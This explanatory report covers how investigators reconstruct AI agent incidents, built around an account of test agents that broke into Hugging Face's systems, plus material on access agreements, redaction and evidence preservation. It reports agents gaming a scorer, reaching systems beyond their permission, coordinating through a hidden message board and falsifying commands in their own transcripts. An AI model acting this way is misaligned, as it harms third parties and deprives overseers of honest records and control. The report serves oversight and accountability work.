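# Investigating AI Agent Incidents After the Fact: Grading Evidence and Keeping Chain of Custody

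## What an AI agent incident leaves behind and what investigators must decide

An AI agent incident is an event in which the use of an AI agent directly or indirectly causes harm. The agent may leak private data, wreck the computer it is working on, or break into a system that nobody asked it to access. Investigators then have to work out from the surviving records what happened, which agents took part and why. Their work borrows from digital forensics, the practice of recovering and interpreting evidence from computers, and from accident investigation in fields such as aviation. It differs from both because the agent often writes down its reasoning, and the company that runs the agent usually holds those records.

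### Agents and their records

An agent is an AI model that runs in a loop. The model receives a task in text and writes a reply. If the reply requests an action, such as running a command or fetching a web page, the surrounding software (the scaffolding) carries it out and returns the result, and the model writes again. A tool call is one such request together with its result. Many agents also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act or answer. A transcript is the stored record of one agent's run. It includes the actions, the results and, if the developer keeps it, the reasoning.

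An AI agent can leave behind a chain of thought, a record of its reasoning that investigators rarely have when a person is responsible. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), a framework for finding the causes of such incidents, cites evidence that models can learn to hide bad behaviour if training penalises them for reasoning about it. An innocent-looking chain of thought therefore proves little. Outsiders seldom see the chain of thought, because reporting to public incident databases is voluntary and the reports usually leave out such sensitive material.

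### The Hugging Face incident

Most of what outsiders know about the largest case so far comes from two accounts from August 2026. One is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), three researchers from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research. The other is the technical report by OpenAI, whose agents were involved.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. In its test, ExploitGym, an agent must exploit one specified vulnerability and retrieve a piece of data, the flag, as proof. A program, the scorer, decides whether the agent has passed. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they all fetched software packages from the same internal store, Artifactory.

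On 8 July some agents discovered they could create directories in Artifactory's cache and that other agents could read the directory names. They turned the cache into a message board, where roughly 1,200 agents eventually traded ways to cheat the scorer. On 10 July one agent found working credentials exposed on the internet for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. At 04:38 UTC on 11 July a malicious dataset file caused a Hugging Face server to return its secrets, and by 16:07 agents were running commands on the company's production machines. Hundreds of agents joined in, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Early on 12 July many of the agents abruptly stopped, for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not determine, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

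Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to suspicious activity in its own research systems, but nobody yet connected that activity with Hugging Face. On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the breach and had found OpenAI's Artifactory hostname during its investigation. OpenAI publicly admitted its models' role on 21 July.

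### The evidence and who holds it

Ezell and colleagues sort the information an investigation needs into three groups: activity logs, documentation of the AI system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools. They derive these groups from three kinds of causes of incidents. System factors are choices made in development, such as the training data or the developer's standing instructions to the model. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information the agent encounters. Cognitive errors are the agent's failures to observe, understand, decide or act correctly.

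The July incident has candidates for all three, and each requires different evidence. OpenAI had trained its main model to be highly persistent, which an investigator would check in the training records. Some of the test tasks had no solution, so an investigator also needs the benchmark itself. The agents also wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the flag. Wijk and colleagues found this belief in the agents' reasoning and messages, and no server log would have shown it.

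The table sets out the main kinds of evidence in the case.

| Evidence | Holder | What it offers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transcripts | OpenAI | Actions and reasoning, run by run, but no times for individual actions |
| Messages between agents | OpenAI; outside services for a small remainder | Requests, shared files, assignments, claims of success |
| Infrastructure logs | OpenAI; cloud and storage providers for their own systems | Network requests, new accounts, changes of privilege |
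| Victim's logs | Hugging Face | Commands run, credentials touched, data reached |
| Model weights and settings | OpenAI | The chance to rerun a model under the same conditions |
| Staff interviews | OpenAI's researchers | How the tests ran and how the company assembled its datasets |

OpenAI appears in five of the six rows. An outsider who wants to know more than the victim knows has to ask the company under investigation, and much of what it provides is attestation, a statement by the investigated party that the investigator has not independently checked. For example, OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that the transcripts were unredacted. They noticed no sign of redaction, which is reassuring but weaker evidence than if they had pulled the files themselves.

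Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports more than 17,000 recorded events in the attacker's action log. The company's later technical timeline, quoted in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, puts the figure at about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July. The company drew on logs that the agent had left on a code sandbox, a rented environment for running programs. The recovered actions begin two days before the first breach of a Hugging Face server, so they include preparations that a victim would not normally see.

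Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, were the hardest evidence to use. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that Wijk and colleagues call HPIM, for "highly persistent internal model". OpenAI deactivated and encrypted HPIM after the incident. This was a sensible precaution, but it kept the outside researchers from questioning the model or rerunning it with one condition changed, which would have been the most direct test of an explanation for its behaviour. The outside researchers filled some gaps by interviewing nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, partly to learn how the company had put together the datasets they were reading.

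### What an investigator may have to establish

A report on an AI agent incident can make up to six different claims, and evidence that settles one may be useless for another.

The easiest thing to establish is usually that an event occurred, provided the victim keeps logs. Hugging Face could describe the break-in, the stolen credentials and the movement between its clusters five days before OpenAI came forward. But parties who agree that an event occurred may still differ on how it unfolded. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that the two companies' first accounts gave materially different attack paths. OpenAI described stolen credentials and an unknown software flaw, while Hugging Face described a malicious dataset. OpenAI's fuller chronology in August includes both the credentials and the dataset, a day apart. Each company seems to have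 started with the part of the attack it could see best.

Hugging Face could not have shown that many agents had communicated with one another, because from its side the intruder looked like a single "autonomous agent framework" spread over a swarm of short-lived sandboxes. Only the contents of the message board reveal that hundreds of agents, launched separately on separate tasks, were asking one another for help. Even then, a posted message proves only that someone wrote it. To show that an agent read it, an investigator needs a transcript in which the agent fetches the message and responds.

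To place a particular agent in the attack, the investigator has to match a name on the board to one run. Agents picked their own names, and any agent could post under any name. On 13 July, one admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another. Wijk and colleagues were at first unsure whether a name always belonged to the same agent. They became more confident after OpenAI gave them a fuller set of transcripts, which let them trace almost any message to its writer.

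Investigators need the developer's records to identify which model drove the agents, because a command on a server looks much the same whatever model wrote it. In its July disclosure, Hugging Face could not tell whether it faced a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or a freely downloadable one. OpenAI's records showed two models, HPIM and GPT-5.6 Sol. The models' settings matter as much as their names here. OpenAI also sells GPT-5.6 Sol, but in these tests it ran without the filters that block dangerous cyber requests in the commercial version. Its part in the attack is therefore weaker evidence about the commercial product than the shared name suggests.

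Motive here means the goal that best explains an agent's actions and stated reasoning, without implying that the agent has conscious experiences. Actions alone leave much about the motive uncertain, since an agent that copies a private dataset may want the answers in it, the credentials, or a clue about something else. Hugging Face had to infer the purpose from outside. In a summary reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), it concluded that the intrusion was an attempt to cheat the evaluation. Wijk and colleagues could use the agents' chains of thought to be more specific about what sort of cheating the agents intended.

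Concealment is harder to investigate because the agent may have tampered with the evidence. Some agents in this incident found ways to make a transcript record one command while a different one ran. A transcript can show an agent planning to hide something or making a clumsy attempt, but it cannot be relied on to reveal a successful one. To detect that, the investigator needs a second record that the agent could not reach, such as a log from a network provider or the victim, and has to check it for disagreements with the transcript.

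Some of these claims also depend on others. If an investigator attributes a message to the wrong run, the findings about participation and motive both fail, because the reasoning in that run doesn't explain why the message was sent. Findings about what happened don't depend on findings about motive, so the break-in at Hugging Face remains a fact even if every theory about the agents' aims is wrong.

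### Who investigates

No single investigator is likely to face all six claims, and the questions each one gets depend on who is asking.

The victim wants to know how the intruder got in, what it reached, whether it is still there and whom to warn. Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials and began to assess whether the breach had affected customers' data. It could do all of this without knowing who was responsible.

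A developer has to stop the activity, find the cause and prevent a repetition, and much of OpenAI's report covers repairs. The developer also has to examine its own conduct, which is harder to do impartially. OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Metz and Stone highlighted one of them in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*: an internal team had noticed models reaching the open internet in late May, some six weeks before the attack.

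Forensic firms answer the questions their clients put to them. Hugging Face hired outside specialists to investigate the intrusion and review its security policies. CrowdStrike, a security company, assisted OpenAI's outside lawyers and helped validate key findings. Work done for lawyers can often stay confidential, so the public may learn that a firm checked something without learning what it found.

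METR and Redwood Research investigated the models' behaviour as outside evaluators, on terms agreed with OpenAI. They examined which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they worked together and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI also asked whether the test itself had contributed. Assessing the extent of the security breach was outside the evaluators' remit, and they relied on the two companies' timelines for some technical details of the break-in.

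Governments ask whether anyone broke the law, whether a company met its duty to report, and whether the rules need to change. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew the source. When OpenAI came forward, The Record could not say whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. The duty to report was also in dispute. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Suhas Subramanyam, a member of the US Congress, said he believed the incident was unprecedented but could not be sure, because reporting was still voluntary. A duty to report also leaves open what the report must contain. The third draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI called for a root cause analysis after an incident, but Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that the EU had not yet described how to conduct one or what information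 to base it on.

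## Agreeing scope, access and redaction with the company under investigation

METR and Redwood Research had no power to make OpenAI show them anything. An agreement they reached with the company on 29 July 2026, nine days after OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, determined what they could see, for how long, and how much of it they could publish. Outside AI researchers investigate by invitation, without the legal powers of a government accident investigator or a court, so the terms of the invitation limit what their final report can establish.

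Only a day earlier, METR had described its ideal investigation in a post about how AI agents tend to behave. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted AI companies to log incidents systematically and examine the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it. Investigators would first establish which models took part, under what conditions and safeguards, how their reasoning developed, whether they deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for causes by asking whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour, whether it had appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address its cause.

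### Questions and dates

The agreement with OpenAI covered most of METR's questions about what had happened but almost none about causes. Six of the agreement's seven questions, on topics from the models involved to concealment, closely matched questions in METR's post. OpenAI requested the seventh, on whether the ExploitGym test had contributed to the misbehaviour.

The seventh question was fair, and the answer was useful. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, and an agent with an impossible task has a strong reason to look for a way to cheat. But the agreement excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training, and an investigation that may examine only the test will tend to find causes there. Wijk and colleagues learned of a possible cause in training when an OpenAI researcher mentioned that the company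 had trained agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. That could explain why so many agents took orders from strangers on the message board, but the investigators could not pursue it.

The agreement also excluded whether the incident was part of a broader pattern and whether the agents would have caused more serious harm in other circumstances. It left out OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the company's own investigation and its planned fixes. METR had acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months and that a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner. This justifies the limits only if someone later investigates the excluded questions.

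OpenAI also set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July. It told the researchers that it chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory, the shared package store, that day, and 13 July because that was the day of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. The researchers had independent support for the end date, since Hugging Face reported shutting the agents out on 13 July and the transcripts were consistent with that. Checking the reason for the start date was out of scope. Almost everything the researchers read dated from 7 July or later. They saw one transcript from the first eleven days, which they had asked for, and OpenAI attested that they were missing no critical steps from the rest of that period.

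The end date also weakened answers to in-scope questions. By 19 July agents held administrator permissions on the cluster of machines running Artifactory, and OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July. Agents could therefore have altered earlier messages during a week for which the researchers had no transcripts. Wijk and colleagues thought this unlikely but could not rule it out. Investigators negotiating dates should ask for everything up to the moment the evidence was copied, even if the harm ended earlier.

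### Data and staff

The table compares the specific access METR requested in its July post with what OpenAI provided. Classifiers here are models prompted to flag a given behaviour. In an ablation experiment, researchers remove part of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes.

| METR's July proposal | The OpenAI engagement |
| --- | --- |
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol for analysing the data; no access to HPIM |
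| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts by the third visit |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers in some depth |
| Classifiers run over the training data | Out of scope |
| Ablation experiments, for deeper investigations | Out of scope |

The researchers had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure either. They asked for datasets and OpenAI's staff assembled them, so the company under investigation made the first selection of evidence. The original plan gave the researchers two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, and the data grew with each visit.

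| Visit | Transcripts | Message-board entries | Analysis limit, tokens per minute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 29–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | About 150,000, later 1.2 million | 40 million |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million | 180 million |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | 400 million |

(A token is a fragment of text, usually a word or part of one. The limit sets how fast the researchers' own AI agents could read and write.)

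How OpenAI chose the transcripts mattered as much as their number. It found the first 285 by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. A search like that finds the agents whose role the company already understands. For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simpler search for any ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the message board's location. It returned 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the earlier set. This rule is simple enough that an outsider can consider what it would miss, which is hard to do with a list of suspicious keywords.

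The extra visits changed the findings. The researchers received the full message board only late on the last day of their first visit, and they wrote in the draft they then submitted that they could not draw confident conclusions. Only on the third visit did they learn that agents had falsified some of the commands in their own transcripts. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three researchers, said in a New York Times article carried by The Indian Express that the team grasped the complex way the agents organised themselves only on its last day at OpenAI. If the engagement had ended on schedule, the public account would have been much thinner and would have lacked one of its most important findings.

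The researchers got the larger dataset partly by being open about the gaps in the smaller one. On 3 August they sent OpenAI a proposal for broader data, but offered to go ahead without it if they could describe the gaps in their report. OpenAI accepted the offer, saying it would need substantial extra time to assemble everything. In the draft of 7 August, the researchers warned that the transcripts covered only a minority of the attack. OpenAI then repeated the analysis, reached a similar result and invited them back to work on a more complete set. On 14 August it agreed to supply most of the data they had requested in a revised proposal. A company has a reason to fill a gap if it expects a published report to describe it, so the right to describe limitations is worth securing even when the company refuses to provide the data.

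OpenAI let the researchers read the logs only in its offices, which made the writing harder because much of the drafting took place elsewhere. Wijk and colleagues name the agent that had probably asked another to look for Hugging Face credentials, and explain that they could not be sure because they wrote the passage off the premises. They also had to get their notes out through OpenAI, which sent their unfinished draft and some supporting material to their outside accounts the day after the first visit. An agreement that keeps the evidence on site should at least let the investigators come back to check their final text against it.

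Wijk and colleagues interviewed OpenAI researchers who were investigating the incident, and describe many of them as forthcoming. METR has since asked for more access, proposing in October that developers allow private interviews with staff, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, which carries a Reuters report. Employees who know of a mistake may not mention it if a manager is in the room.

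### Compute and payment

METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free credits for running OpenAI's models, both in line with its standing policy. It estimates that the team used about $400,000 worth of credits in six days.

Credits are less of a temptation than a fee because the investigators cannot personally profit from them, but they still create a dependence. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the team analysed them with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and could work only as fast as OpenAI's usage limit allowed. OpenAI raised that limit tenfold over the three visits. It also had to switch off its filters for dangerous cyber content, which at first interfered with the analysis because the evidence was full of such content. Wijk and colleagues call this change crucial.

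The researchers praise OpenAI's generosity with the limits, and none of this suggests that it used its control over compute to steer the work. But a less cooperative company could severely slow an investigation without refusing any requests. The amount of compute, the rate limit, the choice of models and the removal of filters all belong in the written terms.

METR has accepted such credits before. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes early, informal evaluation work for which Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies gave METR compute credits and some non-public access. METR added that it did not yet have the formal arrangements and access commitments it thought third-party evaluators needed.

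### Publication and redaction

OpenAI agreed at the start that the researchers could describe the scope and terms of the engagement in broad outline. It could remove any other non-public information from their report, and almost everything they had come to examine was non-public.

OpenAI returned comments in four rounds between 2 and 24 August, three of which included redactions. It also commented on structure, emphasis, clarity and tone, and the researchers made changes in response. The two reports appeared together on 26 August. OpenAI had read the researchers' drafts and drew on their investigation for its own report, but the researchers did not see that report before publication, so they could not correct or respond to anything in it.

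OpenAI restricted the agents' reasoning most tightly. The private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 passages of raw chain of thought, but the company allowed only thirty in the public version, citing intellectual property. The researchers chose the thirty they considered most important and paraphrased others. Curly brackets mark paraphrases, and angle brackets inside them mark parts whose meaning the researchers were unsure of.

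This system is sensible because readers can always tell the agent's words from the investigators'. But it still loses evidence, especially where the evidence is hardest to interpret. In one case, an agent falsified a command in its transcript, then considered whether this could help it fake a legitimate pass. The passage was not among the thirty. The researchers were too unsure of its meaning to paraphrase it, so they report only that the agent seemed uncertain whether the approach would work, and readers can't judge the passage for themselves. A better quota would exempt passages that the investigators find ambiguous.

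OpenAI also removed some figures about the size of the experiments and transcripts, the budgets of certain agents, and parts of the method for estimating how much activity was missing from the transcripts. Most of these cuts barely affect the account of the incident, but outsiders can't repeat the estimate without the full method. The most consequential cut was probably some context about how OpenAI had trained and used HPIM, the main model in the attack. That context is relevant to why the agents behaved as they did, a question the agreement had already largely excluded from the investigation.

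### What a reader can infer from a redaction statement

Wijk and colleagues tried to agree with OpenAI on wording to describe each important cut. On the first page, they state that, apart from cuts noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing "important to our conclusions". Readers can learn from this statement whether anything important was cut without being described.

The statement is useful because it comes from people who saw the text before and after redaction. If OpenAI had removed an important fact and refused to let them acknowledge the removal, they would have had to change the statement or publish a falsehood under their own names. This protects readers only if the company cannot dictate the statement, which is another term to agree on in advance.

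The statement is also narrow, because "important to our conclusions" means important to the seven questions within the agreed dates. A paragraph about a failed safeguard could be deleted without contradicting the statement, because the investigators drew no conclusions about safeguards. The statement also can't cover material that OpenAI never showed them. And it concerns only deletions, so readers can't learn from it how far the comments on emphasis and tone changed the text.

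METR's reviews of risk reports by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, show how much these statements can vary. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* records no specific redactions that Anthropic wanted comment on. But the report it reviewed relied heavily on non-public evidence, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to withhold it. A reader who saw only "no redactions" would overestimate how much of the evidence was public.

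Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) give a fuller statement in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They disclose that Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, that it redacted nothing, and that its feedback led to minor changes but altered none of their conclusions. This covers both what the company could do and what it did, including the effect of its feedback, which the statement on the OpenAI report leaves out. But Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on Anthropic's own internal report and call their review relatively lightweight, while Wijk and colleagues had over a thousand raw transcripts. A review with no redactions but thin evidence should reassure a reader less than a report with many visible cuts and rich evidence.

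### The dispute over independence

Critics accepted that the researchers had worked hard but objected to the terms of the investigation. The New York Times article in The Indian Express reported that OpenAI had dictated those terms, limited the investigation to the week of the attack and let the researchers in for only a few days. The formal window was longer than a week, as the dates above show, but the article's description fits the evidence the researchers read.

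Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of Redwood Research, said in the same article that the outside investigation had covered only a small part of events, and arguably not the most important part. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, was one of the three investigators. Shlegeris thought the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure probably mattered more for judging how severe the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing the problem. OpenAI's report covers the whole two months, but in less depth, and the researchers' remit did not include checking its claims. The public therefore depends mainly on OpenAI's own account of the period Shlegeris considers most serious.

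Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI employee, rejected intellectual property as a reason for such limits. She argued that investigators get access to nuclear and aircraft systems even though the makers of those systems also have secrets to protect. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI employee, objected that companies can run thousands of agents with no oversight or licensing. In his view, better terms for a voluntary investigation would not address the main problem.

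OpenAI replied that the collaboration set an important precedent and that it would use what it had learned to support future investigations better. Wijk and colleagues also call it an excellent precedent. In a footnote, however, they acknowledge that METR's work depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. They write that these considerations affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive claims and conclusions.

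Few investigators would volunteer that they were under this kind of pressure. It is more likely to make them soften an adjective or move an awkward fact to a footnote than change a count of transcripts, so the report's numbers and quotations deserve more confidence than its tone. The report is also unlikely to be a whitewash, since it describes about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacking another company and documents agents falsifying their own records.

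The criticism of the scope is harder to answer than the criticism of the redactions. Wijk and colleagues marked the important redactions, so readers can allow for them, but no one can know what an investigator would have found in a week of transcripts that no outsider has read. The footnote also raises a problem that no redaction clause can solve, since the company under investigation decides whether there will be another investigation.

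### How air-accident investigators, forensic firms and courts handle the same problem

Air-accident investigators also rely on the companies they investigate. Nobody knows an airliner as well as its manufacturer, so the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) names the manufacturer, the airline and other organisations with relevant expertise as parties to an investigation. Their engineers help gather and examine the evidence, much as OpenAI's researchers explained their datasets to METR.

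But the NTSB has the powers that METR lacked. Its own investigator leads the work, it can issue subpoenas, and it takes charge of the flight recorders. Companies may not appoint lawyers or insurers to represent them as parties. They can submit proposed findings, but the board alone determines the probable cause. A party also may not release investigative information without the board's permission. In 2024 the NTSB found that Boeing had broken this rule during the investigation of a door panel that blew out of a 737 MAX 9, and cut off the company's access to the information investigators were producing. In the OpenAI engagement, the company could limit the investigators' access and decide what they released.

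The NTSB's treatment of trade secrets supports Khlaaf's argument. US law generally protects a company's trade secrets when the board holds them, but the board may publish them to protect health and safety after giving the company notice and a chance to comment. A public body therefore decides when safety outweighs intellectual property. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks partly because its evaluators may also work for other AI companies, a worry aircraft makers don't have about the NTSB. This is a good argument for confidentiality between clients, but a poor one for letting the company edit findings about its own incident.

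A forensic firm hired by a victim or developer may see far more than METR did, including live systems, but the client usually decides whether anyone else reads the report. METR accepted less access in return for a public report. When outside lawyers direct the work, as they did when CrowdStrike assisted OpenAI's counsel, the client may claim legal privilege over it, a right to keep it from opponents in court. Courts can reject that claim. In 2020 a US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over the security firm Mandiant's report on a data breach, because the bank had not shown that the report would have looked different without the prospect of litigation.

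Courts require a more exact account of withheld material than a redaction statement gives. Under the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a party that withholds a document as privileged must describe it well enough for the other side to assess the claim, without revealing the privileged information. Lawyers usually do this in a privilege log, which lists each document's date, author, recipients and general subject, and the ground for withholding it. If the other side disputes an entry, a judge can read the document in private and decide whether the privilege applies.

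An incident report could carry a similar log of its redactions. Each entry would give the location and rough length of the cut, the type of information removed, the company's reason and the investigators' view of its importance. Wijk and colleagues did some of this by noting many cuts where they occurred, often with intellectual property as the reason. Readers could also have learned from a log how many cuts the researchers judged unimportant. Even with a log, there would be no judge to rule on disputed cuts. METR and OpenAI had nobody to settle disagreements, so OpenAI made the final decision on the text and METR could only say in its summary that something important had been removed.

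### What evaluators have obtained since

Investigators can get access without giving the company control over publication. One example from before the Hugging Face incident is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of how AI agents used inside companies might act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part and shared non-public information, but the agreements gave none of them the right to approve the industry-level publication.

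METR got better terms in September, when Anthropic engaged it to investigate four cases Anthropic had found in which its models got into outside companies' systems during security tests. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, the initial agreement runs for eight weeks and both sides can agree to extend it. Anthropic promised METR transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and said that its employees could share confidential information. Having eight weeks and the additional transcripts would have addressed two of the main complaints about the OpenAI engagement.

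On 15 October Anthropic went further and embedded six METR employees in the company. They have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they may publish findings on risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, whereas OpenAI could remove anything non-public from the August report. METR may also object to a redaction in public without revealing the deleted text, so readers can learn that the evaluators disagree.

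Anthropic reserves this arrangement for the top level of a three-level scheme it is developing. NDTV describes the lowest level as narrow investigations that need the company's approval to publish. Evaluators at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge. The OpenAI engagement doesn't exactly match any of the three levels, since it combined a narrow scope with raw transcripts and a broad right to redact. The review by Jurkovic and colleagues came out five days after the announcement, but METR had agreed to it earlier, on terms that included a veto.

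The new terms followed difficult negotiations. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. OpenAI has promised a similar embedded arrangement, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

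Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but concedes that the parallel is imperfect. One difference is that regulators choose the bank examiners, whereas Anthropic chose METR itself. Anthropic does require that its evaluators own no shares in the company and don't depend on it financially or operationally. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, while six people will spend most of their time just keeping up with an AI company's internal documents. METR's three investigators had a similar problem at OpenAI, where they ran out of time to read much of what their own analysis had produced.

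The embedded team still cannot see customer data, most details of model architecture or legally privileged material. The exclusion of privileged material could matter most after an incident. If a company runs its internal investigation through outside lawyers, the findings an evaluator most needs may be privileged, and employee-level access would not cover them. Investigators should therefore ask separately for the underlying logs and transcripts, because a company cannot normally make existing records privileged just by giving them to a lawyer.

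## Preserving the evidence and recording who handled it

An investigator who receives a set of logs has to show that they match what the incident left behind. Engineers may have repaired the system, staff will have exported the data, and analysts will have filtered it. Any of them can lose or change something by accident. Chain of custody is the documented history of who collected, held, copied and changed a piece of evidence. In the Hugging Face case, that history has several gaps, and the most serious occurred before anyone copied the agents' message board.

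### Established practice

Three documents describe the usual procedure. RFC 3227 (2002) comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. NIST SP 800-86 (2006) is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's guide to forensics in incident response. ISO/IEC 27037:2012 is the international standard for identifying, collecting, acquiring and preserving digital evidence. All three predate language models, but most of their advice still applies.

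Investigators start with the evidence that will disappear soonest. RFC 3227 ranks evidence by volatility, from the processor's registers and cache through memory, running processes and temporary files to disks, remote logs and archives. Switching off a computer destroys everything at the top of that list, so the RFC advises finishing collection before shutting down. It also advises collecting before analysing.

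Investigators then copy the data without altering it. Opening a file can change its recorded time of last access, so the NIST guide recommends doing all analysis on copies and using a write blocker, a tool that stops the examiner's computer from writing to the original. Some change is unavoidable on a live system, and under ISO/IEC 27037 investigators should record any such change, who made it and why.

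Next, investigators compute a cryptographic hash of the data, a short string that serves as its fingerprint. They put the data in storage that nobody can overwrite and keep the hash somewhere else. From then on, they log every transfer. RFC 3227 recommends recording who found and examined the evidence, where and when they did so, who held it during which period, how they stored it, and how it changed hands.

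### What a hash can show

A hash function turns data of any length into a string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, always produces 256 bits, and changing a single character of the input gives a completely different result. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. If an investigator hashes a file on collection and someone else hashes their copy a year later and gets the same result, the two files are almost certainly identical. If the hashes differ, something has changed. The choice of function matters because some older ones are no longer reliable for this. The NIST guide discusses MD5 and SHA-1, but researchers have since produced different files with matching hashes under both.

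A hash mismatch doesn't show what changed or who changed it. A match shows only that the file hasn't changed since someone computed the first hash, so a hash made on 20 July can't detect tampering on 19 July. It also can't show that a log was complete or accurate to begin with. Anyone who can replace both the file and the stored hash can defeat the check, so the hash should be signed or held by another party.

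Under Rule 901 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a party must offer enough evidence, usually a witness's testimony, to support a finding that an item is what the party claims it is. Since December 2017, Rule 902(14) has instead allowed a qualified person to certify in writing that a copy of electronic data matches the original, typically by comparing hashes. Rule 902(13) allows a similar certificate for records produced by an electronic system that gives accurate results. The party offering the certificate must give the other side notice and a fair chance to challenge it.

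Certification under Rule 902(14) establishes only authenticity. A perfect copy of a false log would pass, and the opponent could still challenge its contents. Evidence without a hash can also be admitted, because someone who knows how it was collected can testify under Rule 901. A missing hash mostly lets the opponent argue that the evidence deserves less weight.

### Why AI evidence is harder to preserve

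*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) adapts the order of volatility to AI systems, listing evidence from shortest-lived to longest-lived.

| Evidence | What limits recovery |
| --- | --- |
| Memory of the AI chips | New requests overwrite it, sometimes within one request |
| The full text given to the model | Lost with the request unless someone logs it |
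| Network and tool traffic in transit | Requires a capture that is already running |
| Memory of the agent software's host | Current tools read it poorly |
| Serving logs | Exist only if the operator turned them on |
| Retrieval stores, the documents an agent can search | Change as people add and remove documents |
| Tool-call traces and the agent's saved memory | Depend on what the agent software records |
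| Model weights and checkpoints | Stable, but usually only the developer has them |
| Training data and its history | Most stable, and often the hardest to reach |

The victim of an incident therefore loses the short-lived evidence unless someone set up logging beforehand, and the durable evidence, which may best explain the cause, belongs to another company. Dehghantanha and Homayoun present their scheme as a starting point and have not tested it on a set of real investigations.

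The list ranks evidence by how quickly it would be lost in normal operation. The July incident suggests that an investigator deciding what to copy first should also ask who is about to delete or lock each item. The worst known loss of evidence in that incident came from a repair, and the worst suspected loss would have come from the agents themselves. Model weights rank second from the bottom of the list, yet within weeks even OpenAI's researchers could not use HPIM, the main model in the attack.

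Unlike a seized disk, an agent's memory and retrieval store keep changing while the agent works, so a copy captures only one moment. If the copy is made after the incident, the document that misled the agent may already be gone. Operators need dated snapshots from before the incident, or a log of every change from which to rebuild the earlier state.

Providers also update and retire models, sometimes without announcing it. A company that rents a model over the internet can save its own requests and the answers, but a month later it may be unable to test the model that produced them. Even a recorded version name is only the provider's label. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", meaning verifiable, timestamped technical proof that links an observed behaviour to the model version, settings, retrieved documents and serving conditions behind it. No standard mechanism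 for this exists yet, so an outside investigator has to assume that the model now on offer is the one that caused the harm.

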